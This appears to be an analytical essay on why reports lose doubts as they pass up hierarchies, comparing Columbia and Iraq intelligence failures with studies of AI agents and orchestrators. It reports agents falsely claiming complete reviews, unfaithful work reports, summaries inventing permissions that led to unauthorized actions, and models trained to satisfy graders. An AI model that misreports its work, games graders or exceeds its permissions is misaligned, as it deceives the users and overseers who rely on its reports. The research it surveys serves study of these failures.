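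The details an orchestrator adds to a brief usually help when it knows the subject. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones. When it searched by itself, the details it added to its queries were right 63% of the time for new books. A single agent can also recover from a bad guess more easily, because it sees the search results and can tell which part of the query it added, while a subagent can't tell which words in the brief came from the user.

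A rule against adding anything would also exclude helpful details. In another case, the orchestrator correctly added that *Sebring* was by Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right book.

False additions explain only part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5's largest fall was on questions about economic growth rates, from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate, yet an orchestrator is unlikely to misidentify a country the way it might mistake a book for a song. On those questions, subagents often ran into blocked web pages and didn't always report this to the orchestrator. In six of eight comparisons, by contrast, the Qwen model did better when it had to delegate than when it worked alone. The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model in every test, so the results don't show what happens when a strong model delegates to a weaker one.

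Agents also add things to their own summaries. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, replayed one coding session many times from the moment just before compaction. The agent had chosen a way to change how a program copies text but hadn't built it yet. It had stated this choice only in its reasoning, which the standard compaction method doesn't show to the summarizing model. Every summary made with that method presented an open question as a negative finding, and some agents then wrote that they had confirmed the finding themselves. Agents kept to the original plan in 13 of 35 runs after such a summary, and in all 15 runs without compaction.

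Woolford and Suzuki also describe research by Wenhui Chu, published in November 2026, in which agents' own summaries contained permissions and restrictions that nothing in the history supported. Some of the false permissions led to unauthorized actions. A prohibition can therefore fail because the writer of a summary omits it or adds a permission that cancels it.

### Whether a conflict of interest is necessary

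A self-interested official would drop much the same instructions as an overloaded one, because results earn him credit while prohibitions and rules about method get in his way. If the division head had had a friend at the banned laboratory, he would have passed on the request to test the wells and left out the ban, just as he did when he was merely busy. The pattern of which instructions fade is therefore not enough to tell whether an official was self-interested or overloaded.

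The agents' loss of instructions is easier to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' study, the summaries dropped instructions to use metric units, which an agent gives up nothing by obeying. The same instruction was kept more often when it came late or when the history was short. An agent that wanted to drop an instruction would have the same motive wherever it appeared, so limited attention is the better explanation.

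Salle and colleagues raise one possible exception. In their benchmark, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused them to start. They suggest, but haven't tested, that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. The cheating would then be a cause of the omission, and the conflict of interest would be within a single agent.

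The orchestrator apparently left out the field name because it didn't recognise that the exact name mattered, which is a failure to select the right information. The name was only nine characters long, so it would have fitted into almost any brief, and nobody gained by leaving it out.

GPT-5's mistake about the Lord Huron song can be explained without a motive or a shortage of space. GPT-5 had only the title and could have passed it on unchanged, but treated it as the title of something already familiar. Tresselt and Spragg's participants also distorted messages toward what they had in mind, as did the supervisor who assumed that the owner of number 9 had heard about the chromium. A longer form would have given the supervisor more room for such assumptions.

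## Whether reports stay distorted when the reporter has nothing to gain

A sentence usually still makes sense after someone removes the words that express doubt, so readers seldom notice the change. Officials can have selfish reasons for removing those words. If people or programs with nothing to gain also remove them, eliminating the conflict of interest won't make reports reliable.

### Columbia and the estimates of Iraq's weapons

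On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after launch. Engineers estimated the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers concluded that it could land safely. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined one of the engineers' slides. According to its title, test data indicated "conservatism", which a reader would probably take to mean a margin of safety. The bottom of the slide listed the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' as 3 cubic inches, so the tests revealed little about a piece 640 times as large. The board concluded that explanations and supporting evidence are often lost as information moves up a hierarchy, and that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing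 that lives were at stake.

The decisive figures were on the slide, so lack of room doesn't explain the distortion. They came last, under a reassuring title, where a busy reader might not reach them or see what they meant. A wish to hide the danger doesn't explain the distortion either, since the same team of engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit.

Pressure better explains what the managers did. They had a tight schedule for building the International Space Station, and they never obtained the photographs. The board also pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. An engineer facing that standard might tone down a doubt he couldn't prove, so pressure may have affected the slide as well.

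In its July 2004 report on the prewar estimates of Iraq's weapons, the US Senate's intelligence committee described another way that uncertainty gets lost. In a few important cases, analysts had based new assessments on earlier ones without carrying over the earlier uncertainties, which the committee called layering.

Suppose one analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes a certain chemical. A second takes that as given and thinks it 80% likely that the chemical is for weapons. A third takes both as given and thinks it 80% likely that the weapons are ready for use. The chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51%, but the third analyst reports it as 80%. Repeated uncertainty absorption produces this error even though each analyst estimated a single step honestly and accurately.

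The committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments about the weapons, although three of its Democratic members wrote separately that the analysts had worked under intense pressure. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that incentives set by senior officials can distort intelligence even when no one orders analysts to change it. These officials decide which threats the agencies study and what kind of work leads to promotion. Analysts risk more from a bad outcome than they can gain from a good one, so they prefer reports that agree with everyone else's.

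McKee was answering Luis Garicano and Richard Posner, who had blamed the trade-offs any efficient organisation must make. But they had also accepted that political pressure may have contributed more, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

McKee also describes an error in which analysts count copies of an observation as new observations, so their estimate looks more precise although they have learned nothing. Four copies of the same data would halve the apparent margin of error. An analyst with a favourite conclusion might do this on purpose, and an honest one might do it by mistake after reading four reports that don't mention their common source.

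Everyone involved in these two cases had a career, so they can't tell us how much would have gone wrong without one.

### Summaries that claim more than their studies

A language model gains nothing by making a medical treatment look better than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the research supported, such as a claim about patients in general based on a result about the patients in one trial.

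Most of the models generalized too broadly even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

A summary has to leave out some details, such as the patients' ages, which can make its conclusions sound broader. But changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" saves no words and turns a result from one trial into a general claim. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, but the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, so the problem was not disappearing by itself.

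### Reviews with unread files

An agent's report on its own work is easier to check, because a program can compare it with the log of the agent's actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks, such as deciding from 221 files whether a payments service was ready for release. The agents had to report how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the prompts pressured them to lie. Each task's files fit within the models' context windows.

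A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. The table shows what they wrote about those incomplete reviews.

| Final report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
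| Disclosed the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so most of these claims can't come from agents that merely overlooked one file in a hundred.

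Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their readers that the review was incomplete.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and they used large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also had no category for the opposite mistake, in which an agent reads everything but reports a gap. So the study doesn't show whether agents err more often in their own favour than against themselves.

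### When subagents do the reading

In another 1,200 runs, six of the models were told to do the same tasks either with subagents or alone. The lower half of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Working alone | Using subagents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
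| Of these, falsely claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these, did not mention the gap | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Of these, disclosed the gap | 19.3% | 6.2% |

Delegation left fewer reviews incomplete, so the share of all runs that ended in a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%. But when a gap remained, the orchestrator was much less likely to disclose it.

Among the incomplete reviews, false claims of completeness became less common, while failures to mention the gap more than doubled. A stronger urge to look successful should have increased the false claims too. The pattern fits missing information better, because an agent working alone has its own file requests in its context, whereas an orchestrator's context includes the files a subagent skipped only if the subagent reports them. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

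The two groups of incomplete reviews also differ, because the second contains only the gaps that subagents failed to close. GPT-5.6 Terra, whose reports were nearly always misleading, accounts for a third of the second group and less than a quarter of the first. This doesn't explain the whole change, because the misleading share of incomplete reviews also rose from 65% to 88% in the three Claude models combined.

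### Reports on real programming work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and agents on public software projects. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or don't support it. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one such claim.

Of 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a developer challenged them, 69% overstated success. Smaller shares misreported something the agent had observed (13%), gave a faulty technical explanation (12%), or credited work or evidence to the wrong thing (8%). Some claims belong to more than one group.

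In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A faithful report could have been about as short as this false assurance. Yang and colleagues suggest it could have said that the plugin had started with the stand-in but still had to be checked in the real program.

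Other mistakes didn't make anyone look better. One agent reported 14 outstanding tasks when there were 10, because it had miscounted the files. Inattention explains this kind of error well enough.

The 69% figure probably exaggerates how far the errors lean towards claiming success. Users notice a false claim of success when the program fails, but they have little reason to challenge an agent that reports less than it achieved. There is also no category for understated success. The collection may also be missing serious problems. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways in which delegation fails, including agents misrepresenting their own actions. The failures these users rated more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

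### Claims that orchestrators pass on unchecked

Someone who relies on a report can repeat its errors without adding any. Before Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests, it had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", and that the draft had not discussed this. Anthropic published the review in the card and called it broadly reasonable. It gave no figures but plans to study subagents in future assessments.

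How much this matters depends on how often subagents' reports are wrong. If each of five reports independently had a 37% chance of containing an unfaithful claim, there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. The 37% comes from reports to developers, and subagents with narrower tasks may do better, but an orchestrator that repeats everything still passes on the errors of all its subagents.

A report can also make a claim sound more certain than it was. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an audio program produced no sound. A subagent's report suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. The orchestrator's final report stated as fact that this component produced a stream without audio data, although nobody had isolated it as the cause.

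Orchestrators sometimes give subagents' reports too little weight. In the tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, one subagent correctly found that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because it recalled the date as 2022. Subagents in those tests also failed to report some unsuccessful searches, and telling them to do so brought only limited gains.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

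Sometimes a warning is missing from every report because nobody looked for the danger, or because the agent that saw it thought it was someone else's problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this effect in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but these goals conflicted. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating only 27 of the 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.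 A single agent usually chose to catch more cases than a team did.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. The order partly reversed on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

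Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated how much of the gap remained after allowing for each of these.

| Differences allowed for | Remaining gap between single agents and teams |
| :- | :- |
| Model only | 24.1 points |
| Also whether anyone tested the program | 18.4 points |
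| Also whether anyone noticed harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether anyone tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Testing and noticing account for about 30%, and trying to fix the problem for another 54%. So leaving known problems alone seems to have mattered more than failing to look for them, although the split depends on the order in which the behaviours enter the calculation. The behaviours weren't assigned at random, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the worse programs. In the news task, the behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

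None of the agents had a rival or a private goal, but those that saw a problem sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to others because it lay outside their assigned part. The researchers point out that developers often want agents to stay within their assignments. An agent that rewrites everyone else's work can also do harm.

Better reporting lines didn't reliably solve the problem. In one version, programmers had to escalate any safety concern to the manager, and in others, agents reviewed each other's work. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who had the authority to fix anything in the system, and so didn't depend on someone else reading about a problem.

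### No room, no check, or a reward for looking successful

Lack of space doesn't explain why reports omitted doubts in most of the cases here, although length limits did remove information in the experiments with 300-character notes. "I opened 60 of the 100 files" fits into any report, and the agents had been asked to describe their scope. The reader's limited attention is a separate problem. The Columbia slide had space for the warning, but its readers still needed time and knowledge to understand it.

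A second possibility is that the agent never checked, so it had no doubt to report. This explains many missed defects. In the file reviews, agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 2% of the others. Not checking may also explain some false assurances about files the agents did open. Some models approved a mathematical proof with a planted error and restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because they recognised the argument and didn't check it against the text in the file.

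Failing to check a file doesn't explain why an agent would claim to have checked it. An agent working alone has a list of its own actions in its context, which shows that it never requested the unread files. It might lose track of a long list, but it could still write that it isn't sure. An orchestrator's false claim is easier to explain, because the list is in its subagents' contexts.

The third explanation is that training rewarded reports that look successful. Suppose a grader gives one point for a report of a finished task and 0.6 points for an honest report of an unfinished one. It checks the log in a fraction q of cases and gives no points if it catches a false claim. A false claim of success then earns 1 − q points on average, so training favours it over an honest report whenever q is below 0.4. Reports can become distorted this way without anyone deciding to lie, as they can when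 officials are promoted for pleasing reports.

There is some direct evidence that this happens. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to insert assurances of success into its output. The assurances raised its scores from the model that judged it but did not make the simulations more accurate.

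Anthropic examined summaries of about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model gave final answers more confident than its reasoning could support. In one episode, it guessed B on a cube-folding puzzle because B seemed typical for such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had never worked that out. The puzzle was short and nothing limited the length of the answer, so a lack of space is unlikely to explain the overconfidence.

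Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In an expense audit whose prompt mentioned no grading, the translations referred to a grader. This suggests the habit of satisfying graders can persist when no grader is mentioned, but the evidence comes from an early version of the model and from transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. On other tests, Opus 5 pointed out the flaws in every data analysis it was given and disclosed its own lazy or bad behaviour more often than its predecessors.

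The reward explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues offer it as an untested interpretation. They also describe a variant in which no grader ever rewarded a false claim. If all the training tasks were easy enough to finish, a model could learn to report success without ever encountering a case where that report was false. Models also learn from text written by people, who publish more accounts of finished work than of work they abandoned halfway, and this might also lead models to overclaim.

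Attempts to correct the problem have had mixed results. OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 94% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Anthropic, however, found that its Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task.

If training is responsible, the distortion resembles the effect of self-interest, even though the subagent has no career to protect. It would also be harder to remove by changing the circumstances, because moving a subagent to a different task doesn't undo its training, whereas a supervisor brought in from another district has no stake in the tannery.

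### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A researcher would therefore have to vary the training itself. They could start with a set of unfinished reviews with complete logs, each containing one reason for doubt that the reader needs to know about, such as an unread file or a test that ran only on a stand-in. Using the same reviews in every condition keeps differences in the quality of the work from affecting the comparison.

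A model then writes the report under one of eight combinations of conditions. It has a limit of either 50 or 500 words. It gets either a short note about the review or the full log and files, which it may consult before writing. It has also had further training from one of two graders. One grader reads only the final report and rewards apparent success, while the other compares the report with the log and rewards accuracy. The two trained versions should start from the same model and practise on the same tasks.

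| Explanation | Change that should restore the missing doubt |
| :- | :- |
| No room in the report | Allowing 500 words |
| The writer never checked | Giving it the log and files |
| Training rewarded apparent success | Using the grader that compares the report with the log |

In the conditions without the log, the short note should sometimes include the doubt and sometimes omit it. Even a perfectly honest writer can't report a doubt that is missing from the note, but if the note includes the doubt and the report doesn't, the writer dropped information it had.

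With 100 reports in each combination, the researcher could compare 400 short reports with 400 long ones, and do the same for the other two changes. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points when the rates are near 50%. The researcher would need about four times as many reports to detect an effect of the same size when testing whether two changes reinforce each other, for example whether training for apparent success does more damage under a tight word limit. The researcher should also train several copies of the model in each way, because two training runs can differ by chance.

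The scoring also has to penalize unnecessary doubts. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ending every report with an uninformative warning that something may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues propose testing an evaluator by giving it an overstated, a faithful and an overly cautious report of the same work. The evaluator should give all three the same credit for the work but different scores for the reporting. The researcher could run this test on the accuracy grader before using the grader for training.

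The most informative reports would come from the model trained to look successful, when it has 500 words and can read the log. If it still leaves out the doubt under those conditions, and the model trained for accuracy includes it, then neither a lack of space nor a lack of information can explain the omission.
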